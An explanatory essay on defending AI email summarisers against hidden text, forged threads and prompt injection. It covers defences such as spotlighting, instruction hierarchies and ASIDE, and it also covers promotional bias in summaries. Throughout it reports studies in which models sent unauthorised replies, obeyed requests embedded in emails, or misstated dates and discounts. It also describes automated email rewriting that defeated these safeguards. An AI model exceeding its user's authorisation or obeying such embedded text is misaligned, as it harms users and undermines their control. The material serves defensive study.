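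*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used a check of this kind to test whether visitors could see instructions on web pages. The researchers opened each page in headless Chrome, waited 30 seconds for it to load, and located the suspicious text. They counted the text as invisible if the browser didn't display it, or if it was extremely small, cut off, too low in contrast with its background, or covered by something else. An email summariser can apply the same tests to every piece of text and keep only the text that passes. It must also remove invisible characters, because a visible sentence can contain them.

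Rendering takes more computing than reading code, and pictures in email complicate it. If the software loads them from the shop's server, it may trigger the tracking pixel, and the shop will record that the customer has opened the message. If it doesn't load them, white text on a dark picture loses its background and looks hidden, so the check throws out a legitimate headline.

Which text appears on screen also depends on the mail program. A web developer commenting on Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability of HTML Emails* (2024) complained that mail programs support styling unevenly and generally less well than browsers do. Text that is invisible in Chrome may therefore be visible in Outlook, or the reverse. A provider such as Google or Apple can render the email the way its own program will show it. An add-in maker has to approximate this and would benefit from testing with the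 programs its customers use.

The biggest loss is wording inside pictures, which the text of the rendered page doesn't include. The software can run text recognition on the pictures or give the model an image of the whole email.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that turns all text from outside sources into an image of black letters on white. Models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text, and they are less likely to follow the same words in a picture. The researchers tried to break the defence with automated attacks that adapted to it and with 144 hours of attempts by human experts. On a set of tasks for AI agents, the highest attack success rate fell from 98 to 10 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Forcepoint's test, and from 83 to 31 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. With fixed attacks on the same benchmark, the defence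 also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Haiku completed from 71 to 62 per cent.

This method still needs a visibility check, because it draws whatever text the software supplies and would make a hidden sentence legible in the image. A screenshot of the displayed email would leave out the hidden sentence but include the shop's pictures. Zhang and colleagues didn't test screenshots, and they say their defence doesn't protect against attacks that arrive as images.

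Rendering also drops alt text. A blind customer's screen reader speaks that text aloud, so "what appears on screen" is the wrong standard for this customer. The assistant could pass alt text to the model for customers who use a screen reader, labeled as the sender's description of a picture. The shop could still abuse it, but the customer would hear the same words the model received.

Whether to pass preheaders to the model is less clear than it seemed in the last section. In Apple Mail, the AI summary replaces the preheader, as Salesforce notes, so nobody sees it. Resend reported in 2024 that Apple's summaries would ignore this hidden text, which is the right choice for an inbox that no longer displays it. Where the inbox does show a preheader, the software can pass on the part that fits in the preview.

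When rendering fails, it usually leaves something out. This is mostly better than adding something false, because a customer who opens the email can find the missing discount. But an omission can be serious. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* gives the example of a technical manual whose pressure limit is in a part of the page that some programs skip. The summary then omits the limit, with no sign that anything is missing. According to the study, this is harder to notice than a false statement. A summariser that couldn't read a picture, a footer or an attachment should therefore show a notice about it next to the summary.

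If a developer can render the email, the rendered text is the best default. Stripping is a reasonable fallback for a small add-in. The raw source is hard to justify when strangers can send email to the mailbox.

### What happens to versions B, C and D

None of these methods examines what a text says, so they treat version B, version C and a hidden version D alike, even though only B is honest.

With the raw source, all three reach the model. With stripping, the outcome depends on how the shop hid the text. An honest shop will probably use the standard preheader style, which every list includes, because it has no reason to use another. A shop that wants its false discount to get through has a reason to look for a style that the list lacks. Unfortunately, stripping would therefore tend to remove B more reliably than C over time.

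Rendering removes all three, as long as the software also ignores the plain-text copy whenever an HTML copy exists. If version B's offer appears only in a picture that the software can't read, the shop will need a visible line of text instead.

### Visible text can steer too

In September 2026, Gibney separated the two factors that the August test had combined. Forcepoint made six versions of an email, with the false details in plain view, below 30 blank lines or hidden, each with and without an instruction to the AI. 三村 (2026) explains in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, a Japanese account of the test, that this time the false details were in a second message made to look like part of the same thread. The real invoice was for 8,650 euros, and the forged message gave the amount as 46,200 euros.

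The false amount and the false date appeared in all 60 summaries, ten for each version, including the ten in which the forged message was in plain view and contained no instruction. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports the same conclusion. In all three versions that had an instruction, however, it made the four correct details that Forcepoint was looking for disappear from the summaries.

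So in this test, hiding the forged message only kept the recipient from noticing it and didn't cause the model to repeat the false amount. The September test had the same limits as the August one (no guardrails, one mail program and a temperature of 0), and a commercial product might do better. But a visibility check wouldn't have helped with the versions in plain view, because it would have correctly found that the forged message was visible. A provider could compare a quoted message with the real one, if the customer has it in their mailbox.

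Honest senders also influence summaries through visible text. BuzzStream's *AI-Generated Email Summaries* examined 628 summaries of emails to journalists and found that 82 to 87 per cent of the content came from the first half of the email. BuzzStream sells software for such emails, and summaries of coat advertisements may follow a different pattern. If the pattern is the same, the coat shop can make its exclusion of last season's models less likely to reach the summary by putting it at the bottom, where advertisers put exclusions anyway.

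Version D doesn't need hidden text either. The footer could include the shop's request to be the customer's preferred shop, printed in the same small grey type as its postal address, and the request would pass every check described here.

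## Tell the model what is content and what is instruction

The assistant should treat the request in version D as something the coat shop wrote, not as an instruction to follow. People make this distinction without thinking, but language models can't make it reliably.

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the provider's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of *tokens* (words or fragments of words). The software usually puts markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned in training how text tends to continue after them. A sentence in the email can still affect the answer just as a sentence from the user would.

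Databases had a similar problem. Suppose the coat shop's website looks up customers by surname, and its software pastes whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can change the command and perhaps read the whole customer list. This is called *SQL injection*. Programmers can prevent it with *parameterised queries*, in which the software sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever arrives in the slot as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

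Language models have no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes training and markers as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection the way they can SQL injection.

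A model can act on a request in an email even when no attacker wrote it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, simulated an email client with Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. They told it to summarise some emails and never to answer requests found in them. In one email, Daniel wrote to the recipient about a team event and asked them for a confirmation. The model called the function for sending email and confirmed.

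### Why "ignore all instructions in the email" is the wrong rule

Instructions are often the most useful part of an email. If a landlord writes "reply by Friday", a summary that omits the deadline has failed, and so has an assistant that replies without being asked. The model has to report the instruction without obeying it, and a prompt that tells it to "ignore" instructions doesn't distinguish reporting from obeying.

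Sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow the instructions in a document. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That sentence is content if the user has requested a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that examines only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

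In 2024, OpenAI's researchers rejected a blanket rule of refusing all instructions in untrusted text. According to Willison's summary in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, they reasoned that some of these instructions are harmless and that refusing them all may make the product worse.

A rule about instructions also misses cases that depend on whether a claim in the email is true. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real. An assistant that disregards everything in the email will disregard genuine approvals too.

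Letting the assistant obey trusted senders is not a safe substitute for separating content from instructions. Chang and colleagues classify prompt injections along nine dimensions, one of which is the trust status that a system gives to a source. They warn that trusting a source doesn't make its content harmless or authorise every instruction in it. For example, a company may trust all internal mail, including mail from a dishonest employee. A customer who adds the coat shop to their contacts presumably wants to see its emails, but hasn't asked the shop to choose where they buy boots.

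A better rule is that the assistant can learn from an email what its sender wants and claims, but only the user can authorise the assistant to act on it. Under this rule, the assistant reports the landlord's deadline. If the user answers "do what he asks", the assistant may reply, because the user has now authorised it.

### How to measure the separation

Zverev and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. They treat the model, *g*, as a function with two inputs: a task *s* and some data *d*, such as an email. They then add a short extra request *x*, the *probe*, once to the data and once to the task, and compare the answers:

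sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*) is the set of answers the model might give, with their probabilities, when the probe is in the data, and *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) is the same set when the probe is in the task. D measures how much the two differ, and E averages this difference over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that is equally likely to carry out the probe in both places scores zero.

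Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has far too many possible answers. The researchers therefore estimate it with a *witness*, a word that will almost certainly appear if the model carries out the probe and almost certainly won't otherwise. In one test, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. The witness is "murder". The estimate is a simple fraction:

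separation = (tests where the witness appears with the probe in the task but not with the probe in the data) ÷ (all tests where it appears with the probe in the task)

Suppose a developer runs five such tests on an email summariser:

| Test | Witness appears with the probe in the task? | Witness appears with the probe in the email? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Separated |
| 2 | Yes | No | Separated |
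| 3 | Yes | Yes | Not separated |
| 4 | Yes | No | Separated |
| 5 | No | No | Not counted |

The separation score is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent. Test 5 doesn't count because the model couldn't answer the question even when it was part of the task, so its failure to answer it in the email isn't evidence of separation. The researchers also calculate a *utility score*, the share of all tests in which the model carries out the probe when it should. Here it is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent.

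A high separation score doesn't guarantee a good summary. The model gets full marks if it leaves the probe out, so a summariser that dropped "reply by Friday" would seem to separate perfectly. The probes are also harmless questions, some phrased urgently but none designed to get past a defence.

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, all now old. Without special measures, the models scored between 13 and 73 per cent, and the more capable models in a family tended to do worse. The researchers suspect that these models are better at doing two tasks at once, so they do both. When the prompt stated which block was the task and which was data, GPT-4's score rose from 21 to 95 per cent. But GPT-4 had helped to write the test data, and it still carried out hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data.

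Further training raised the average separation of the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but their average utility fell from 67.8 to 50 per cent. A developer needs both numbers because a model can become safer by following fewer instructions, including the user's.

### Mark the untrusted text

*Spotlighting* means marking or transforming untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several versions. In *delimiting*, the software puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model never to obey anything in between. In *datamarking*, it inserts a special token throughout the text. The software can also encode the text, for example in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits. The model then has to decode the email before summarising it, and a weak model will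 make mistakes.

Spotlighting requires the software to identify untrusted text. This is easy with email, because the sender writes the subject line and body and usually chooses the display name. Spotlighting also requires the model to follow the warning, which is harder to ensure because the warning is just more text in the prompt.

Google's researchers tried a version for Gemini that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the phrases that trigger an attack, and it mostly preserved the quality of summaries. The researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages. If their explanation is right, the markers help more by disrupting the attack's wording than by showing the model which text came from the email.

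Later results are mixed. *AgentShield* (2026) notes that spotlighting roughly halved attack success on GPT-3.5 in the original study, and reports a new test on four models. Spotlighting helped Llama 3.3, made no difference to DeepSeek-V3, and raised attack success on GPT-4o mini by 3.3 percentage points. The paper summarizes these results as "no benefit or a regression in three of four", which is a little harsh because one of the three, GPT-5-mini, resisted every attack even without spotlighting and so couldn't show a benefit.

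*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) found that spotlighting modestly reduced attack success on GPT-4o mini, from 48 to 40 per cent. However, episodes with the most severe outcomes, in which the model gained extra privileges or escalated through several steps, rose from one to three. The study presents this as a paradox, but a difference of two episodes could easily be chance.

Telling the model which part is data may achieve even less against a real attack. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested such a prompt on Qwen3-32B, an open model, with standard attacks on AI agents. Attack success fell only from 46.8 to 45.2 per cent. GPT-4's high separation score came from questions on topics such as crows, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles text written to override the user.

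The test closest to version C, in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), used customer-support tickets instead of email. A model had to send each of 300 tickets to the right team. Adding one line that falsely named another team as correct cut its accuracy from 87 to 33 per cent. The false line succeeded in only 12 per cent of cases with spotlighting, 11 per cent when it was put in a separate field for unverified claims, and 23 per cent with a warning to ignore such claims. But a program that could try up to 100 variations on each of 40 tickets defeated both the separate field and the warning on at least 98 per cent of them. The tickets were short and often ambiguous, so a false hint may have had more influence than it would in a clear advertisement.

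Spotlighting is easy enough to add that most developers should try it, but they need to test it on their own model, since it may do nothing or even make matters worse.

### Train the model to rank its sources

Models can also be trained to give some sources priority over others. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models were vulnerable partly because they often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. OpenAI's current order, from highest priority to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool. System messages come from the company that provides the model, and tool messages contain whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. The method depends on the software putting each text in the right category. If a developer pastes an email into the user's message, the email is no longer marked as lower priority than the user's own words.

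Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) state the rule precisely in *IH-Challenge*. The model should start with all possible answers and go through the sources from highest to lowest priority. At each source, it should keep only the answers that satisfy that source's instructions. If none would remain, it should ignore the source's conflicting instructions and move on to the next source.

Suppose the mail provider limits summaries to 40 words, the customer asks for a summary in French, and the coat shop's email asks the assistant to name the shop first. The assistant can satisfy all three requests, so under a literal reading of the rule it should comply with the shop's. A ranking settles only conflicts, and a shop can often steer an assistant without contradicting the provider or the customer. The provider therefore has to create the conflict itself by stating in its own instructions that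 requests in emails have no authority over the assistant.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN. A second model, without safety training, writes a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then tests and revises it several times. GPT-5-Mini receives a reward if a short program finds that its answer kept the rule. Because the attacker revises its messages against the improving model, the attacks get harder as training continues.

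This could teach the model to refuse anything that looks suspicious, so the researchers added harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and counted a refusal as a failure. A version trained without these requests was slightly more robust, but it scored 61 per cent for helpfulness on OpenAI's safety tests, compared with 77 per cent for the version trained with them.

The trained model's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. On an internal set of prompt injections, including some meant to make an agent send malicious emails, robustness rose from 44 to 100 per cent. This set was fixed in advance, so a perfect score doesn't mean the model can resist new attacks.

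A tougher test used 127 paid workers, who could refine their attacks and earned bounties for success. Their attacks succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked each answer, the figure fell to 7.1 per cent. The tasks were the same types used in training and didn't include email summaries. Training also made the model's answers slightly worse. They beat an older OpenAI model's answers in 66 per cent of comparisons, down from 71 per cent. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished one, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

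Other work suggests that models still don't reliably follow the ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models followed a low-ranking request over a higher-ranking one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which open models did about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

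Four or five ranks may also be too few for some assistants. The hierarchy gives an employer, a bank, an aunt and the coat shop the same rank, because all their mail reaches the model as tool output. An email summariser doesn't need finer ranks, because none of these senders has authority over it, but an assistant that takes instructions from a manager, a colleague and a client would. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models can follow up to 12 numbered levels, with no attacker. The best models got fewer than half of the 853 tasks right, though a model failed a task if it broke any one of several rules. The results suggest that an assistant that needs finer ranks shouldn't rely on the model to apply them.

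### Build the distinction into the model

The closest equivalent to a parameterised query is changing how the model represents text. A model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Normally the word "send" gets the same numbers whether the user or the coat shop wrote it, and the model must infer from context whether it belongs to an instruction.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a word a different embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) depending on whether the word is part of an instruction or data. The software labels every token as one or the other. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation preserves the relations between words, but it marks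 every word in the email, and nothing the sender writes can remove the mark. The model needs some further training to learn to use the mark, for which the researchers used about 52,000 ordinary examples without any attacks.

ASIDE assumes that the software knows each token's role in advance, which the researchers say is true of email clients. They tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Compared with the same models trained with ordinary markers and a warning, ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points and left utility about the same in most cases. On one standard set of indirect text injections, average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent. On a harder set, it fell only from 45 to 36 per cent, and it rose for one model.

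The researchers also checked that the rotation itself was responsible. When they gave the probes in the data instruction embeddings and changed nothing else, the model carried out almost twice as many of the probes.

Even so, ASIDE doesn't separate instructions from data as strictly as a database does. The database can't run the contents of the slot, whereas the model has only learned that rotated text is usually something to process. The tests covered only single exchanges, and the attacks weren't adapted to the defence. ASIDE also requires modifying and retraining the model, which the maker of a small Outlook add-in who rents a model from another company can't do.

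### Check which instructions the model is about to follow

Kang and colleagues accept that a model may be about to follow the wrong instruction and try to catch it before it does. Their system, IntentGuard, is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and it works in three steps:

1. The model lists the instructions it intends to follow, once at the start of its reasoning and again at the end.
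2. The software compares each item on the list with the input to find out where it came from.
3. If an instruction came from untrusted text, the software either asks the user to confirm it or masks the passage and runs the model again.

This suits email better than a filter for suspicious sentences. A professor's email explaining how to submit homework looks like instructions, but the software only needs to intervene if the assistant plans to submit the homework itself. A summariser can likewise report "reply by Friday" without triggering an alarm. If the user wants the assistant to complete the to-do items in an email, Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way is for the user to mark that text as trusted, which the confirmation step lets them do.

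IntentGuard was tested on two benchmarks for AI agents, with attacks adapted to each defence. On the first, it cut the strongest attack's success rate against Qwen3-32B from 72.3 to 9.2 per cent. On the second, which uses real websites, the rate fell from 100 to 8.5 per cent. IntentGuard raised no false alarms on harmless tasks, and performance on them fell in only one of four settings, from 84 to 81 per cent.

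The method depends on the model listing every instruction it follows. Under the strongest attack on the first benchmark, the model carried out 10.9 per cent of the instructions without having listed them. The software can't trace an instruction that isn't on the list, so IntentGuard is better as an additional check than as the only safeguard before an action.

### The argument that the problem is permanent

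These methods all try to stop a model from obeying text that should only be data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this addresses a shrinking part of the problem. They start from *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its context. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. They judge an assistant's actions in the same way. For example, whether it should send a reply depends on who really asked for it and what the user has allowed. An attacker can tell a lie about these facts that, if true, would make the action right.

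Suppose an email states that the customer reserved a coat by phone and asks the assistant to confirm. The customer may have reserved it, or the shop may have made this up. If the assistant can't check, it has the same information in either case, so it will confirm with the same probability, *p*. It will therefore confirm a false reservation with probability *p* and block a real one with probability 1 − *p*. More training can change *p*, but these two error rates always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. For example, an assistant that confirms 30 per cent of the time will confirm 30 per cent of false reservations and block 70 per cent of real ones.

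The proof is correct, but it supports less than the paper's title suggests. It isn't specific to language models, since a human secretary with the same information would face the same choice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show such a pair of worlds exists for every assistant, and that better verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, the assistant could check a record of the customer's reservations or ask the customer. They answer that attackers can invent endless situations and that each check covers only some of them. This argument is persuasive for an assistant that runs somebody's affairs unsupervised.

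The proof is much less persuasive for a summariser. "The shop writes that you reserved a coat" is accurate whether or not you reserved one, so the summariser can include it without risking either error. The proof also treats the two errors as equal, though one may be much worse than the other. An assistant that always asks before confirming anything will block every real reservation at first, but the customer can approve each one with a click.

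Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested email assistants on 4,200 pairs of business emails they had written. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which in one version falsely claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply. When the user had asked only for a summary or something similar, the assistant should never have replied, but Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54 per cent of the emails with the false claim. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88 per cent.

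The false claim explains little of these bad results. Without it, the two models still replied to 50 and 85 per cent of the emails. Their main failing was going beyond the user's request, whether or not anyone lied to them. The experiment shows that training against typical injections doesn't teach a model what its user has authorised, and may make it worse at judging this.

In a further test, another model rewrote the emails up to 15 times in each of three separate attempts, with feedback after every try. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for the original emails. The rewritten emails often included a forged message from the user. The best of them also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases. The researchers had told the assistant to send replies directly when it judged this appropriate, without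 drafting them first or asking the user. Showing the user a draft would have given them a chance to stop the reply. Software that searched the Sent folder for the quoted message might also have exposed the forgery.

### The case for limited uses

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves consider separating data from instructions justified for simple uses, and one of their experiments shows how much a clear limit can help. They gave assistants email threads that combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user had stated that external messages needed their approval, neither model sent any. The older GPT-5.2 still sent the message in 12 per cent of cases, down from 65 per cent. Nobody was trying to deceive the assistants, so the test shows only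 that clear limits help prevent honest mistakes.

Current models can resist most deliberate attacks and still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. In tests of a new model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a single attempt at indirect injection rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

The second measure matters more when a sender writes to many people. Suppose the coat shop has 200,000 customers who use the same assistant, and version D affects 0.5 per cent of the answers, or 1,000 customers. These cases may not be spread evenly over different emails, because all the customers receive nearly the same text and the same model reads it. A given wording may work on almost none of them or on tens of thousands. If the shop can test emails on its own account, it can look for a wording that works before sending it to everyone.

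Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the assistant does with the email. David C advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and not to use a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. If an assistant only summarises advertisements, a failure produces a misleading sentence, and the customer can still open the email. For this use, a well-trained model with clear instructions and email text marked as content is a reasonable choice. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for an assistant that pays invoices, unless something other than the model limits what the assistant can do.

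Version C remains a problem even for an assistant that never obeys an email, because its false discount is content and not an instruction.

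## Write a summary that reports the offer without promoting it

A good summary of an advertisement gives the sender, the offer, its conditions and its end date. It also attributes the offer to the sender, as in "the shop is advertising 30 per cent off", because "winter coats are 30 per cent off" would be the assistant's own claim. Attribution won't stop every customer from believing the claim, but it shows them who made it.

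### Two summaries of version A

This would be a good summary of the coat shop's plain advertisement:

> The coat shop is advertising 20 per cent off winter coats until Sunday. The offer excludes last season's models.

And this would be a bad one:

> Great news! You can save 20 per cent on winter coats. Hurry, the offer ends soon!

The bad summary has the right discount, but it doesn't name the shop, so "you can save" reads like advice from the assistant. "Great news" is an opinion, and a customer who already owns a coat may not share it. The exclusion is missing, so somebody who wants one of last season's coats will make a wasted trip. "Ends soon" pressures the customer to act instead of giving a day they could plan around. "Hurry" is a request that benefits the shop, and here it seems to come from the assistant. Unlike the landlord's "reply by Friday", it can be left out, because the only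 consequence of ignoring it is missing the sale, which the deadline already covers.

If the inbox has room for only about 40 characters, the assistant could write "Ad: 20% off some coats until Sunday", which is 35 characters long. The summary can leave out the sender's name because the inbox already shows it. The customer can tell from "some" that the offer excludes certain coats, though not which ones.

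A developer can make promotional summaries less likely by having the model fill in a form with fields for the offer, the conditions and the deadline. The software then adds the sender and builds the sentence from the form. This leaves little room for promotional phrases such as "great news", and an empty conditions field is easier to notice than a missing clause. The values in the form can still be wrong.

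### Mistakes that nobody intended

In a newsletter to marketers, Oracle reported that AI summaries "routinely" get dates and discounts wrong. Zeta has collected cases of discounts above 100 per cent, card digits shown as a bill, and an asterisk read as a zero. Inbox Monster describes an Apple summary that exaggerated a bedroom company's Black Friday discount, which the email gave as $100 off. Another Apple summary reduced a bank's email about money to its unsubscribe link. People in the email business picked these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often summaries go wrong.

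Some summaries attach a condition to the wrong thing, even though every word of the condition may come from the email. MediaPost mentions a case in which shoppers seemed to need credit approval to buy anything, when only the company's credit card required it.

In emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn't Hallucinate Flight Changes*, a traveller describes a Gemini card that showed a flight's old times struck through and new ones beside them. The airline hadn't changed anything. Gemini had taken the return flight's times from the same booking and presented the two flights as one rescheduled flight. The card also gave the flight's duration as 25 minutes. The traveller checked the weather for an explanation and looked into compensation before noticing the error.

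Software can catch some of these errors by checking that every amount, percentage and date in the summary also appears in the email with the same unit. This would stop a summary that turned $100 off into 100 per cent off. It wouldn't have helped the traveller, because the return times did appear in the booking, and it wouldn't catch card digits shown as a bill. For bookings and invoices, it is safer to copy the relevant line from the email, including its label, than to let the model rephrase it.

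Emails made entirely of pictures cause another kind of failure. When Oracle tested them, Apple sometimes displayed a message that the email was too short to summarize. Android's AI filled its longer summaries with the sender's identity, points from the footer and a mention of the unsubscribe link. It used alt text only when the email had little other text, and Apple ignored alt text. Inbox Monster later ran the same three emails with and without live text. According to Salesforce's *5 Tips to Help Marketers Navigate AI Email Summaries*, the picture-only versions produced results ranging from a suggestion to unsubscribe to a repeat of the subject line, though Gemini consistently did better than Apple.

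"Too short to summarize" is the most useful of these results to the customer. A summary of the footer looks like a summary of the offer, so the customer may conclude that the email contains nothing else.

### Order and emphasis

A sender can also change a summary by reordering the email. North Coast Communications' *Study Finds Apple's AI Email Summaries Can Alter Message Emphasis* (2025) reports 60 tests of Apple Mail's summary function on two iPhones. The consultancy emailed itself several versions of four texts, including the Gettysburg Address and a State Department press release. Reordering the information changed the summary in ten of twelve tests. Changing or deleting only the first sentence did so in fewer than half. Identical emails sometimes produced different summaries, so some of the ten changes may have been chance. The texts were much longer and more famous than a coat advertisement,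 and Apple's model seemed to recognise some of them.

This fits marketers' advice to put the offer first. Inbox Monster adds that when an email contains three requests, the AI will usually pick the wrong one for the summary. A provider's software should therefore check the whole email for conditions, especially the end, before writing the summary.

Summaries can also change the tone of a text. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had several models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then compared the sentiment of each text with that of its summary. On average, the sentiment changed in 26 per cent of cases, for example from neutral to positive. In 10 per cent of cases, the summary drew noticeably more on the beginning of the text.

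UC San Diego's account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, focuses on an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62 per cent more likely, not "32% more likely" as the university describes it.

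The researchers had chosen summaries with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can change what people intend to buy, but not that a typical one does. An earlier version of the study, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports the direction of the changes. In summaries of product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. With three of the four models, all of them small or old, this happened in 6 to 7 per cent of summaries, while a change from neutral to positive happened in 2 to 3 per cent.

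In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) found the opposite on Tripadvisor. They compared the AI summaries of 905 hotels with 96,630 customer reviews, using a program that scores a text's sentiment from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The difference of 0.23 is very large by the usual statistical standard (*d* = 1.30), and it was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

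Part of that difference may come from the measurement. The scoring program adds up positive and negative words and compresses the total, so a text with many positive words and one complaint scores close to 1. A fair summary of mostly favourable reviews would therefore score close to 1, while the average of the individual reviews includes some very low scores. The scoring method less easily explains the larger gap for poorly rated hotels. The two studies also differ in that Alessa and colleagues gave the models one review at a time, while Tripadvisor's summaries combine many.

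A summary that combines many texts can also give too much weight to repeated messages. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews overweight fake ones because fake reviews resemble each other in wording and the summary software looks for recurring themes. For the same reason, a weekly briefing might give more space to a shop that repeats its offer in five emails, though Zhai and Ching didn't study email.

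Because the direction of the bias differs between products, telling the model to "be less positive" could make some summaries worse. Researchers at UC San Diego tried 18 remedies, and none worked in every case. Developers have to compare their own model's summaries with the original emails, and check separately for lost conditions and added praise.

### How promotional wording affects a model's choice

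Someone with three coat advertisements in their inbox may also ask the assistant which offer is best, and it then has to weigh one shop's wording against another's. The closest research is on AI shopping agents, which pick products on a user's behalf. The model received no instructions from the seller in any of the experiments below.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time, with randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels. A "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent, while an "Overall Pick" label from the shop's platform raised it to between 20 and 43 per cent. Models evidently discount text labelled as advertising slightly, which supports labelling promotional mail before a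 model compares it. A sender who could imitate the platform's endorsement would gain far more than they would lose from the advertising label.

In a second experiment, another AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying model, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points.

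Experiments with more models show how much the effect of promotional wording depends on what else the model can compare. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in more than 80,000 trials. One product might carry an extra line, such as a best-seller claim or an offer of free shipping. When both products had the same price and rating, the line shifted the product's selection rate by roughly 10 to 60 percentage points for 14 of the models. The effect was usually smaller when prices and ratings differed, as they normally do. For GPT-5, it fell from 53 to 13 points.

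The paper's figures for promotional lines don't support its description of the models as more susceptible than people "across all measured dimensions". In the 30-person comparison, which used products with different prices and ratings, the lines changed people's choices by 9.9 points. Eight of the 17 models reacted more strongly than people did and nine less. Those eight were often far above the human figure, though, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 37 points.

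Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured persuasion in money. Counting choices has a weakness: at equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with a strong best-seller claim almost every time, but it did the same for a product with one extra neutral sentence. To separate them, the researchers raised the price of the product with the extra sentence until the model chose it only half the time:

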